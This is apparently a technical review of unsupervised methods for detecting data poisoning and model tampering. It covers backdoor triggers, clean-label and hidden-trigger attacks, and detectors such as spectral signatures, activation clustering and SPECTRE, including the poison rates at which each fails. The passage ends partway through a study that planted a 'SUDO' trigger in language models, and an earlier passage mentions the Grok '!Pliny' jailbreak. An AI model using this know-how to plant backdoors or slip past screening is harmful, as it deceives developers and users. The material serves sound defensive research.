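# Unsupervised machine learning as a defence against data poisoning and model tampering

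## How AI systems are tampered with and what unsupervised detection is

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training data so that the model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. In model tampering, the attacker does this by changing the finished model, usually its weights (the numbers set during training), or the files and software around it. Unsupervised detection is one defence against both. A program learns what ordinary training examples, models or activity look like, without labelled examples of attacks, and flags whatever departs from that pattern.

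*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a common reference for the names of attacks on learning systems. It classifies attacks by the stage at which the attacker intervenes, what the attacker controls and what the attacker wants to achieve. This section starts with the stages because they largely determine who can do what.

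### One system, from collected text to deployment

Suppose a bank wants an AI assistant to answer its customers' letters. It downloads the weights of a general language model that an outside developer trained on text it gathered from the web, refined with human feedback and put online. The bank then trains the model a little further on its own correspondence and runs it on rented servers. The outside data, models, software packages and services that go into such a system make up its AI supply chain.

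Data collection is the most exposed stage, since almost anyone can put something on the public web. Some dataset publishers distribute only a list of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their pages. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, lists states, criminals, corporate competitors, insiders and people with few resources among the plausible attackers. It may be enough for them to leave corrupted material where a developer is likely to collect it, without breaking into a protected system.

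This easy access comes with less control. Banerjee, in an essay on AI integrity, calls the tactic "spray and pray" because the attacker cannot know whether the poisoned pages will survive the developer's filters or whether later training will undo their effect. Even so, the attacker may need only a small number of documents (about 250 planted a backdoor in one experiment). Banerjee also describes a case that apparently nobody intended, in which Grok 4 trained on X posts full of one well-known jailbreaker's prompts. By Banerjee's account, a user could then disable the model's safety guardrails just by typing "!Pliny".

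Training depends on code, much of it from third parties. Someone who can alter a library or a random number generator can damage a model without changing the training data. Vassilev and colleagues cite an attack on dropout, a routine technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. By manipulating this randomness, an attacker could lower the model's accuracy on chosen classes.

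Fine-tuning, the further training that turns a general model into a useful assistant, relies on smaller and mostly private datasets. Banerjee concludes that an attacker needs inside access at this stage, and adds that an insider can read the filtering code and write examples that will pass it. Access is probably somewhat broader than that, because developers may collect instructions and preference ratings from large numbers of hired or volunteer participants, any of whom could contribute poisoned examples.

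Whoever publishes a model's weights online controls what they contain. An attacker can offer a pre-trained model with a backdoor, and researchers have found backdoors that persist after the downloader fine-tunes the model or gives it additional safety training. The bank may also add someone else's adapter, a small file of weight changes that specialises an existing model (LoRA is the usual kind), and the adapter's author can then influence how the assistant behaves too. Attackers can also use the bank's own fine-tuning data, because customers wrote the letters in it. If several banks train one model together by federated learning, in which each participant trains locally and sends weight updates to a central server, a dishonest participant can send a malicious update.

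Models can also be tampered with after deployment. A person with access to the servers could replace the legitimate weights with a poisoned version, which, as Banerjee notes, bypasses every check on the data. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, describe attacks on hardware, including one in which a single flipped bit in the stored weights planted a backdoor. Deployed assistants also read outside documents while they work. Hershkovitz treats the corruption of those documents as data poisoning, whereas Vassilev and colleagues classify malicious instructions in them as indirect prompt injection. The narrower definition of data poisoning is more convenient for discussing detection, because corrupting a document that the assistant reads does not change the training data or the weights, so there is no poisoned model to find.

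### The kinds of tampering

In one of the oldest cases of data poisoning, researchers showed in 2008 that an attacker could disrupt a spam filter by sending spam containing long runs of words that appear in legitimate mail. A filter that trained on those messages began to treat ordinary words as signs of spam and blocked mail that people wanted. NIST calls this availability poisoning because it affects everyone who uses the model. It is usually easy to notice because standard performance figures drop. Targeted poisoning is harder to notice because the attacker changes the model's answers on only a few chosen inputs, and overall accuracy hardly changes. For both kinds of attack, the poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker controls. If the attacker controls 500 of 50,000 examples, the rate is 1%.

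A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. BadNets (2017), which Vassilev and colleagues identify as the first backdoor poisoning attack, added a small patch to some of the training images and changed their labels to a target class. The trained model classified ordinary images normally but put any image with the patch, which was the trigger, into the target class. NIST calls the trigger a "backdoor pattern", and many authors call the backdoor a "trojan". The attacker must poison the training and later present the trigger to the finished model. In the bank's case, the trigger might be an odd phrase in a letter that makes the assistant approve any refund.

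A careful reviewer could have caught the wrong labels in BadNets. Clean-label poisoning is harder to catch this way because every altered example keeps a label that looks correct. For example, an attacker might leave the label "dog" on a picture of a dog but change its pixels slightly so that the model learns a false association. This matters most where the attacker supplies examples and somebody else labels them. In malware detection, for instance, anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, and anti-virus signatures determine its label. Clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples than attacks that use wrong labels.

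An attacker can tamper with a model's weights directly without changing its training data, so screening that data will not detect the attack. For example, an attacker could download a popular image classifier, adjust its weights so that it labels any picture with a certain sticker as "stop sign", and upload the result under a similar name. NIST calls this model poisoning, a term that also covers malicious updates in federated learning.

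Researchers disagree about how hard such changes are to detect. Banerjee gives direct changes to weights a lower priority because they leave clear forensic traces. A developer who has saved regular snapshots during training will see the error jump when somebody zeroes weights or adds noise to them. In their survey, Abbasi and colleagues describe changes to weights as distinctively hard to detect. The two views are more compatible than they seem because they rest on different examples. Banerjee considers crude damage in a laboratory that keeps its own records, while the survey covers careful edits that preserve normal accuracy, often in a released model. The bank is in the worse position because it has only the downloaded model.

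### Why defenders do without labelled attacks

The obvious way to build a detector, training a classifier on many items labelled as tampered or harmless, often fails when the events to be detected are rare. The standard reason, given by Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, is that labelled anomalies often do not exist, and those that do seldom cover all the ways something can be abnormal.

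Vassilev and colleagues describe only a few documented real-world poisoning attacks. In 2016, users corrupted Microsoft's Tay chatbot within a day. Large campaigns tried to mis-train Gmail's spam filter, and somebody submitted near-identical ransomware samples to the VirusTotal service so that it would misclassify that family. All of these attacks exploited systems that kept learning after release, and nobody could train a detector of language-model backdoors on them.

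Researchers can create their own attacks to train a detector. Meta Neural Trojan Detection, for example, trains a classifier to predict whether a model contains a backdoor, using thousands of smaller stand-in models as training examples. Training these models takes a lot of computation, and the resulting classifier depends on which attacks its designers thought of. Abbasi and colleagues describe how attackers can get around such assumptions. Many established defences work well against a fixed patch that recurs across images, but in an input-aware attack, a generator network produces a different trigger for every image, so a defence that looks for a recurring patch won't find one. An attacker who knows the defence can vary the trigger deliberately to evade it.

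Without labels, a detector cannot distinguish harmful data from data that is merely unusual. Ruff and colleagues give the example of a dataset of cat pictures. A dog is an anomaly in the strict sense because it comes from a different source, a LaPerm is an unusual cat because the breed is rare, and a newly bred variety is a cat that the data did not yet contain. The same methods flag all three. A defender who screens training text will likewise flag rare dialects and odd file formats along with any poison. Failing to flag poisoned data is a more serious error. Screening assumes that poisoned examples typically differ from the others, and Hershkovitz observes that screening tools work less well when the attacker has designed the examples to look valid.

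### Two settings under one name

Authors use the word "unsupervised" for two quite different situations.

Sometimes the defender has a trusted set, a collection of examples or models they believe are untampered. The detector learns the normal pattern from this set alone, and the defender then checks new items against that pattern. The bank might use 2,000 letters that its own staff wrote to check a purchased dataset.

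Perhaps more often, the defender has only unlabelled data with an unknown number of tampered items mixed in. The defender must then learn what is normal from data that include the attack, which is possible only by assuming either that the tampered items are few and scattered or that they are numerous and similar enough to form their own group.

Sources define "unsupervised" differently. *Novelty and Outlier Detection*, part of the guide to the widely used Python library scikit-learn, uses the term for learning from data that mix normal and anomalous examples. It calls learning from clean data "novelty detection" and classes it as semi-supervised. *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection* (2022), a survey, treats learning from unlabelled data that are all assumed to be normal as a special case of the unsupervised setting. Research on poisoning uses both definitions.

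A trusted set is a form of supervision, because somebody has labelled every item in it as harmless. Those labels cost money to obtain and can be wrong. For instance, operators of industrial plants often retrain their attack detectors on recent sensor readings, because the plant's normal behaviour drifts. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker can exploit this by imitating the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining, so that a later attack passes as normal. A detector that needs a trusted set therefore can't be compared on equal terms with one that doesn't, even when both are described as unsupervised.

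The difference also determines which attacks a method can catch. Standard outlier detectors for mixed data assume that anomalies lie in sparsely populated regions, so the anomalies must not form a dense cluster, according to the scikit-learn guide. With clean reference data, the anomalies can form a dense cluster, provided that the reference data are sparse in that region. Backdoor poisoning tends to produce such clusters, since a few hundred examples with the same trigger may well resemble one another closely. In mixed data, they can look like a common kind of normal example.

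A defender can try to approximate a trusted set by filtering data that mixes clean and poisoned items. The first such procedure for unlabelled data, applied to network traffic, trains many models on separate portions of the data and has them vote on each item. It still assumes something about the attack, though the assumption is milder: the attack must affect only a minority of the portions, so that most of the models never learn to accept it.

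### Four families of detector

Each method below takes an item as a list of numbers. These may be simple measurements or the item's representation, which is the set of activations a model computes when it processes the item. The method returns an anomaly score that measures how far the item departs from the normal pattern, and the defender flags every item whose score exceeds a chosen threshold. Ruff and colleagues formally define the ideal case, in which anomalies are the points x where p⁺(x) ≤ τ, with p⁺ the probability density of normal data and τ some small number. In practice nobody knows p⁺, and the families of methods differ mainly in what they use instead.

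**Distance and density.** The simplest substitute is distance from the average, but plain distance ignores the shape of the data. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for shape:

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here μ is the mean of the normal data and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each measurement varies and how the measurements vary together. Suppose the bank records the lengths of each customer's letter and its reply, both in standard deviations from the average, and the two have a correlation of 0.8. A long letter with a long reply sits at (2, 2), and a long letter with a very short reply at (2, −2). Both points are 2.83 from the centre by ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are about 2.1 and 6.3. The second letter stands out because it breaks the usual relation between the measurements, though neither measurement is remarkable by itself. A poisoned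 example that answers a long triggered letter with "Refund approved" could look like this. The formula suits data that form one elliptical cloud. For other data, density methods compare each item with its neighbourhood. The local outlier factor divides the average density around an item's nearest neighbours by the density around the item itself. A value near 1 is normal, and a much larger value is suspicious.

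**Clustering.** A clustering algorithm divides the items into groups of similar members, and the defender looks for a suspicious group. This suits closely packed poisoned examples, which a density method can miss. To detect backdoors, Activation Clustering groups the training examples by their representations to try to isolate the poisoned ones in their own cluster. Clustering algorithms also divide harmless data, so the defender needs a further rule, such as a limit on size, to decide which group is suspect. There also have to be enough poisoned examples to form a group. Vassilev and colleagues report that data screening in general works better when the attacker controls a relatively large fraction of the data, and worse against stealthy attacks.

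**Projection onto principal components.** Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the data vary most. The defender keeps the leading few, projects each item onto them and measures how much of the item is lost. In the bank's example, the leading direction is the diagonal on which both lengths rise together, and it accounts for 90% of the variance. Projecting onto this diagonal leaves the point (2, 2) unchanged because it lies on the diagonal, but reduces (2, −2) to zero because it lies at right angles to it. A defender can also look for items with extreme values along a leading direction, which makes sense if the poison is itself a main source of variation. An attacker can exploit PCA because variance depends on squared deviations, so a few extreme points can change the directions substantially. One remedy, proposed for detectors of abnormal network traffic, chooses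 the directions by median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme points can barely shift.

An autoencoder is a neural network with two halves. The encoder compresses an item of, for example, 1,000 numbers into 50, and the decoder tries to restore the original 1,000 from those 50. The network is trained on normal data to minimise the difference between the original and the restored version. Since 50 numbers cannot hold everything, it has to rely on regularities in the training data, and it distorts items that lack them. The size of the distortion is the anomaly score. An autoencoder is in effect PCA with curved surfaces allowed in place of flat ones, which helps with complicated data such as images. But this flexibility also means that if the training data contains enough poisoned examples, the autoencoder may learn to restore those too, which lowers their scores. One autoencoder-based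 intrusion detector was designed on the assumption that malicious items made up less than 2% of the data.

The families overlap. Ruff and colleagues treat PCA as a reconstruction method and add a family of one-class classifiers, which learn a boundary around the normal data directly. No family is always best, and the choice of measurements often matters as much as the method. A measurement with a wide range of values can dominate the distances between data points and hide an anomaly that is obvious in the other measurements.

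### Scores, thresholds and errors

Someone has to choose the threshold that turns an anomaly score into a decision. In scikit-learn, the user can do this by stating the expected contamination, the share of anomalous items in the data, and the library sets the threshold to match. If contamination is set to 1%, the detector flags about 1% of the data even if nobody has tampered with it.

Two rates describe how a detector performs at a given threshold. The true positive rate is the share of tampered items it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. At a false positive rate of 1%, a detector raises 10,000 false alarms on a million harmless documents. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. How many alarms are real also depends on how common tampering is.

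To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold and measure the area under the curve (AUROC). The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen tampered item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. If four harmless items score 1, 2, 3 and 6 and two tampered items score 5 and 7, the tampered item scores higher in seven of the eight pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875.

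AUROC is convenient, but it can mislead because it gives weight to thresholds that nobody would use. If every tampered document scores above 95% of the harmless ones but below the remaining 5%, which are just unusual, the AUROC is 0.95. A defender who can tolerate a false positive rate of only 1% would still catch none of the tampered documents, because the threshold would have to be higher than all their scores.

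## Finding poisoned training examples in a model's learned representations

A poisoned training example can look ordinary. If the trigger is one discoloured pixel, the photograph that contains it lies well within the normal spread of its class, and an anomaly score computed from the pixels will probably miss it. A defender can instead train a model on the suspect data. The model learns the backdoor, and the defender can then often identify the examples responsible from the model's representations of its training data.

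### Why poisoned examples separate

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, explain the effect with a traffic-sign classifier. The attacker sticks a note on pictures of stop signs and labels them "speed limit". After training, the network classifies both real speed-limit signs and stop signs with a note as "speed limit". It detects the features of a speed-limit sign in the real signs, but the features of a stop sign together with the note in the poisoned pictures. The activations of the last hidden layer still reflect this difference.

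*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) adds a reason to expect the difference to be large. The trigger alone predicts the label of every poisoned example, so training rewards a network for amplifying it. The paper's experiments fit this account, since the signal was too weak for its test to detect in the raw pixels but was detectable in many of the network's later layers. On cruder measurements of the representations, such as vector length, the clean and poisoned examples overlapped substantially.

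### Spectral signatures

The method of Tran and colleagues looks for the extra variance that a group of poisoned examples adds to its class:

1. Train a network on the whole suspect dataset.
2. Take all the examples that carry one label, and record the network's representation R(xᵢ) of each.
3. Compute the mean representation R̂ and subtract it from each.
4. Find v, the direction along which the centred representations vary most (their first principal component).
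5. Give each example the score τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̂) · v)², its squared distance from the mean along v.
6. Remove the examples with the highest scores, repeat for every other label, and retrain from scratch on what remains.

The method needs no trusted set, but the defender must supply an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples. It removes 1.5 times that number from every class, including classes with no poisoned examples. With ten classes and a bound of 250, it removes 3,750 examples, of which at least 3,500 are harmless.

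Tran and colleagues also define when this should work. Let D be the distribution of clean representations in a class and W that of the poisoned ones, and let ε, less than one half, be the poisoned share. The class as a whole then follows the mixture F = (1 − ε)D + εW, with mean μ_F, and v is the top eigenvector of its covariance matrix, which is the direction of greatest variance. D and W are ε-spectrally separable if some cut-off t > 0 satisfies both of these conditions:

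Pr[ |⟨X − μ_F, v⟩| > t ] < ε for X drawn from D

Pr[ |⟨X − μ_F, v⟩| < t ] < ε for X drawn from W

The condition requires that fewer than a share ε of the clean points lie further than the cut-off from the overall mean, measured along v, and that fewer than a share ε of the poisoned points are closer than the cut-off. Tran and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the squared distance between the two group means is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is an upper bound on the variance of either group in any direction. Rarer poison therefore has to lie further from the clean data for the guarantee to apply.

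They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. To one class they added 250 or 500 mislabelled images with a trigger, for instance cars with a brown pixel and the label "cat". The filter removed every poisoned image in nine of the 16 runs in their main results. In the worst run it missed 57 of 250, but retraining still cut the attack's success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a model trained on clean data. The filter also worked on a more varied class, made by merging cats and dogs into "pets", where it missed at most six poisoned images.

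### When the top direction misses the poison

An invented example in two dimensions shows how the method succeeds and how it can fail. Suppose a class contains 950 clean points, with a mean of 0 on both axes, and 50 poisoned points, with a mean of 6 on the first axis and 0 on the second. Within each group, the variance is 1 on the first axis and 1.5 on the second. Plotting the points along the first axis would clearly reveal the poison, but the method has to find that axis by itself.

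Mixing two groups with different means adds ε(1 − ε) times the squared gap between the means to the variance. On the first axis the variance is therefore

1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 36 = 2.71.

The means are equal on the second axis, so the variance there remains 1.5 and the first axis is the direction of greatest variance. The overall mean on the first axis is 0.3, so a typical poisoned point scores (6 − 0.3)², or about 32, and a clean point at the centre of its group scores 0.09. If both groups are normally distributed, a cut-off of t = 3 misclassifies about 0.4% of each, far below the 5% that the definition allows. Removing the 75 highest-scoring points would remove nearly all the poison and about 25 clean points. The guarantee does not cover this case because its condition, which is sufficient but rather cautious, requires a squared gap of 6 × 1.5 / 0.05 = 180, and the squared gap here is 36.

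Now suppose that only one point in 4,000 is poisoned, a rate of 0.025%. The variance on the first axis becomes

1 + 0.00025 × 0.99975 × 36 ≈ 1.009,

which is below 1.5. The method now scores every point along the second axis, where the poisoned points look like all the others. They are as far from the clean data as before, but there are too few of them to determine the top direction. In this example the change comes at a poisoning rate of about 1.4%.

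Clean images in a class also vary strongly along some directions. In one experiment by Tran and colleagues, the two largest singular values, which measure spread along the two leading directions, were 1,194 and 1,116 for the clean bird images. Adding poisoned plane images raised them to 1,613 and 1,207. The poison accounted for the strongest direction in this case, but might not have with far fewer poisoned images.

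### Activation clustering

Spectral signatures rank the examples in a class but don't determine whether the class contains any poison. Activation clustering, the method of Chen and colleagues, addresses that question. The defender again trains on the suspect data and collects the last hidden layer's activations for each label. Distances become less informative in very many dimensions, so the method first compresses the activations with independent component analysis, a relative of PCA. It then splits them into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups points around a fixed number of central points.

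Since k-means returns two clusters even for a clean class, Chen and colleagues offer three ways to judge them:

- Retrain without the suspect cluster and let the new model classify it. Clean examples should mostly receive their own label, and poisoned ones the label of the class they came from. The cluster counts as poisoned if more examples go to the most common other class than to their own.
- Compare sizes. In their experiments k-means split clean classes roughly in half, and it put poisoned and clean examples in different clusters more than 99% of the time. A cluster smaller than the largest share the attacker could plausibly control is therefore suspect.
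- Compute the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters describe the data. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15 when no clean data are available to set one.

A person can then check the result by averaging the images in each cluster. For the traffic signs, the average of the suspect cluster showed a stop sign with a note on it. The method also worked on film reviews, where the attacker added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative.

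Activation clustering was, as far as its inventors knew, the first way to find backdoor poison without trusted data, but it still fails when poison is rare. On the invented data above, k-means stops isolating the poison when the poison rate falls to roughly 3%, a higher rate than the one at which spectral signatures fail. Below 3%, splitting the clean points in half brings the points closer to their cluster centres than separating out the poison would.

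### SPECTRE

In the invented example, spectral signatures fail because the clean data vary more on the second axis. Hayase and colleagues published a remedy, SPECTRE, in 2021. It first rescales the data so that clean examples vary equally in all directions, a step called whitening, and then looks for directions with extra variance.

At a poisoning rate of 1%, the variance on the first axis is about 1.36, still below the 1.5 on the second, so spectral signatures choose the wrong axis. Rescaling each axis so that the clean points have a variance of 1 leaves 1.36 on the first and 1 on the second, and the poison stands out. But the defender doesn't know the clean variance, and rescaling by the variance of the whole class would set both axes to exactly 1 and erase the signal. SPECTRE therefore uses robust estimates of the mean and covariance, which a minority of unusual points can't shift much.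 It then ranks the examples by a score based on the amplified directions.

Very low poisoning rates are still hard to detect. At a rate of 0.025%, the whitened variances would be 1.009 and 1, a difference smaller than the roughly 0.02 by which chance alone moves a variance in a class of 4,000 points. SPECTRE also needs an estimate of the number of poisoned examples to decide how many to remove.

### Where the separation fails

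The argument that the network reaches the same answer in two different ways is most convincing when the poisoned examples have wrong labels, and weaker for clean-label poisoning. The network can classify a poisoned picture of a frog labelled "frog" by its ordinary frog features, so the picture's internal representation may not differ much from those of clean frog pictures.

Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, built an attack that puts no wrong labels or visible triggers in the training data. They slightly adjust the pixels of an image from the target class until a pre-trained network represents it much like an image of another class with the trigger on it. They then tested the spectral signatures filter on ten pairs of classes, each with 100 poisoned images among 800 clean ones, and specified which class was poisoned. The filter removed 135 images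 per pair. It caught no poisoned images in eight of the pairs, and 55 and 8 in the other two. Removing 135 images at random would have caught 15 on average. The filter may have done poorly partly because Saha and colleagues retrained only the network's final layer, so the earlier layers could not learn to amplify the poison.

Results against more recent clean-label backdoors are mixed. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, poisoned 10% of one CIFAR-10 class with each of four attacks. Activation clustering reduced the success rate of one attack, Narcissus, from 91% to 4%, but lowered ordinary accuracy by about five percentage points. It had almost no effect on the other three, all variants of an attack that selects which images are most worth poisoning. One variant still succeeded 89% of the time and the other two 94%. With SPECTRE, these attacks succeeded between 56% and 90% of the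 time.

Outside image recognition, the methods can fail completely. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Boboila and colleagues, 2024) considers classifiers that distinguish malicious from harmless network traffic using tables of measurements. With 714 poisoned records in the training set, a rate of 0.5%, removing the 1,000 records that spectral signatures ranked highest caught 4.8 poisoned ones on average. Removing 1,000 records at random would have caught about five. SPECTRE often failed to finish. Activation clustering never identified the poison and kept marking clusters of 20 to 100 records as suspicious, far fewer than the number of poisoned records. Severi and colleagues suspect that small, fully connected networks structure their representations differently from the larger image networks these methods were designed for.

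Results also vary between image datasets. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tests SPECTRE on an attack against training sets that a developer has compressed into a few synthetic images. SPECTRE separated the poison on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, but its accuracy never exceeded 50% on STL10, even though the researchers had restricted the search to the poisoned class. Subtle triggers are a further difficulty. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), the representations of clean and poisoned CIFAR-10 images do not separate well when the trigger is a single pixel. Tran and colleagues did remove most of their single-pixel poison, so such triggers probably make detection harder rather than impossible.

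Researchers have since applied spectral signatures to other kinds of data, including program code, but success against one attack is weak evidence of success against another. Adaptive attackers have deliberately removed the separation between poisoned and clean examples that all these methods depend on, and researchers have proved that poison can be indistinguishable from naturally occurring features of the data.

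### Checking labels with a model that never saw them

Searching a poisoned model's features may work poorly even when nobody is trying to evade the search. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, demonstrate this with FLIP, an attack that changes only the labels of training images. Flipping 3% of the labels in CIFAR-10 made a network classify 99.7% of the truck images containing the trigger as deer.

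One of their checks asks whether an image's label agrees with the labels of its nearest neighbours. For an image i with k neighbours, the score is the share of them that disagree:

d(i) = (1/k) · (number of neighbours whose label differs from that of i)

Dey and Islam kept this check and the labels fixed and changed only the network that supplied the representations. For an attack that labels dogs as cats, the AUROC was 0.546, barely above chance, with the poisoned model's own representations, and 0.967 with those of DINOv2, a public image model trained without labels. As a control, they trained the original network on correct labels and got 0.995, so the architecture did not cause the poor result. Training on the wrong labels had taught the poisoned model to place mislabelled dogs among the cats.

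A stronger version of the audit compares each image with the average representation of every class and flags images that fit another class better than their own. Before scoring, it recomputes each average after dropping the 20% of the class's images furthest from it, since some of those may be poisoned. The defender needs no trusted examples but does have to trust DINOv2, which is itself a downloaded model.

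The practical advantage lies mainly in how much clean data the defender loses. For each method, Dey and Islam counted the clean images it would delete in order to catch 90% of the poison:

| Method | Trucks to deer | Dogs to cats |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 11,145 | never reached 90% |
| Activation clustering | 8,630 | 23,617 |
| SPECTRE | 8,555 | never reached 90% |
| Class-average audit on DINOv2 | 69 | 2,082 |

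The older methods have to delete images from every class because they can't identify which one is poisoned. If SPECTRE is given the poisoned class, it removes 83% of the poisoned images and 1,739 clean ones for dogs and cats, which nearly closes the gap. No real defender would know the class or be able to set the cut at exactly 90%.

After retraining on the filtered data, the success of the truck attack fell from 99.7% to 0.2% with the audit and to 1.0% with SPECTRE. The dog attack was harder to stop. Its success fell from 94.7% to 24.3% with the audit but only to 51.3% with SPECTRE, even though SPECTRE had deleted 10,000 images and the audit 2,728. Dogs and cats look alike, and Dey and Islam found 265 dog pictures that could be labelled "cat" without conflicting with the labels of most of their neighbours, but no truck pictures that could be labelled "deer" in this way.

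Checking whether labels fit their images requires a model that did not learn those labels, but a detector that searches for traces of a backdoor needs the poisoned model's own representations. When Dey and Islam moved activation clustering to DINOv2, its AUROC within the poisoned cat class fell from 0.903 to 0.122. Activation clustering ignores whether a label fits the image and looks for a minority cluster, which exists only because the poisoned model has learned the backdoor. DINOv2 has never encountered the attack, so its representations do not contain that cluster.

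The same experiments show how AUROC can mislead. Confident Learning, a standard method for finding wrong labels, scored 0.959 on the dog attack, and the class-average audit scored 0.951. Yet with the same number of deletions, the attack still succeeded 67.3% of the time after Confident Learning and 25.7% of the time after the audit. Dey and Islam therefore recommend judging a filter by the model that results from retraining.

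Dey and Islam tested the audit on one dataset, one network design and, in effect, one trigger. DINOv2 also represents CIFAR-10 images well enough that comparing each image with its neighbours in those representations identifies the right class 96.3% of the time. The audit might do much worse on medical scans or satellite images, which they did not test.

### Density clustering for tables of measurements

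For network traffic there may be no suitable public model, and many security classifiers are decision trees, which have no hidden layers to examine. Trusted data also take a lot of work to produce, because an expert has to analyse each record. Severi and colleagues' method therefore works directly on the measurements and needs no trusted data.

It relies instead on two assumptions about the attacker. The first is that clean-label attackers in this field want malicious traffic to pass as harmless, so the poison should be among the records labelled "harmless". The second is that an effective trigger should use measurements that strongly influence the classifier. The defender trains a decision tree to rank the measurements and keeps only the most important, in this case four out of about 1,100. A density-based algorithm called OPTICS then groups the harmless-labelled records into clusters. Since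 the poisoned records share a trigger, they tend to fall into a few clusters.

To find the poisoned clusters, the method first treats the largest cluster as clean. It trains a classifier on that cluster and the malicious records, measures the classifier's error on every other cluster, adds the clusters with the lowest error to the clean set, and trains again. Poisoned clusters should be left until last because they are unlike the rest. Severi and colleagues stop once they have added 80% of the clusters to the clean set.

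With a classifier built from decision trees, discarding the remaining clusters reduced the attack's success rate from between 51% and 88% to at most 6.5%, but also removed rare legitimate traffic. An alternative is to keep the suspect records and overwrite their most important measurements with values from clean records. This generally preserved more of the classifier's performance, but the attack still succeeded up to 11% of the time.

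The method was less effective when the classifier was a neural network. Between 11% and 32% of the poisoned records passed the filter, and the network's F1 score, which combines the share of malicious traffic it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, was only 46% to 65%. With a stealthier trigger that imitates the normal relations between measurements, 31% to 65% of the poisoned records passed the filter even with decision trees, although Severi and colleagues note that this trigger is also less effective as an attack. An attacker could also choose less important measurements for the trigger, though this would probably weaken it too.

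### Cleaning from a few verified examples

Han and colleagues take the opposite approach with SAGE, which needs a small set of training examples that an expert has verified. By default, the set has 20 clean examples (two from each CIFAR-10 class) and two poisoned ones. The poisoned examples are labelled attacks, which a trusted set would not include, so SAGE is not strictly an unsupervised method. It does show that even two such labels can help a defender a lot.

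Training a classifier on 22 examples would be hopeless, so SAGE fits nothing to them. It uses a network trained beforehand on a separate image collection to place similar pictures close together, and estimates the probability that a new example i is poisoned as a weighted average over the verified examples j:

ĝᵢ = Σⱼ exp(τ · sim(i, j)) · gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ · sim(i, j))

Here gⱼ is 1 for a verified poisoned example and 0 for a clean one, sim is the cosine similarity of the two representations, and τ controls how strongly the weighting favours the closest examples. SAGE removes the new example if the result is at least 0.5, which requires the two poisoned examples to have at least as much total weight as the 20 clean ones. This happens only when the new example is much more similar to the poisoned examples than to the clean ones.

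Han and colleagues tested this mainly on clean-label attacks without a trigger, which aim to change the model's answer on a single chosen image. On CIFAR-10, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average and held the attacks to a success rate of 5% or less. It removed fewer than 1,000 of the 50,000 images, though between 35% and 51% of those it removed were clean. EPIC, which needs no verified examples and drops isolated points during training, also held one of these attacks to 5%, but it discarded about 20,000 images.

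SAGE did less well against the four backdoors described above, which still succeeded 13% to 46% of the time. On Tiny ImageNet, a larger dataset with 200 classes, it found only about half of the poisoned examples, but this was enough to lower the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%.

Verified poisoned examples are hard to obtain. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisoned images when only the picture, not the label, had been changed. An expert might find two after a model has misbehaved and the cause has been traced, but a defender screening a new dataset will often have none. The choice of clean examples also matters. When Han and colleagues drew them at random instead of evenly from every class, SAGE removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean images instead of about 200. They did not test what happens if one of the supposedly clean examples is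 poisoned.

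## Screening text, code and agent records before a language model uses them

Most of the methods in the previous section compare examples that share a label. Language models learn mostly by predicting each next token (a word or part of a word) in unlabelled text, so a defender has no labelled classes to search for outliers. A large web collection also contains text as varied as recipes, court judgments, chat logs, source code and lists of part numbers, so many harmless documents look more unusual than a well-written poisoned one.

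The poison can also make up a far smaller share of the data than in the image experiments.

### How little poison is enough

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to poison some percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested this assumption in a joint project of the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. They used about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training, so the smallest model read 12 billion tokens and the largest 260 billion. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents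 at random through the text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, and repeated every configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, and then several hundred tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues chose this harmless behaviour because they could measure it without further training. They had each model continue 300 clean excerpts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and an increase of more than 50 meant the text was visibly damaged.

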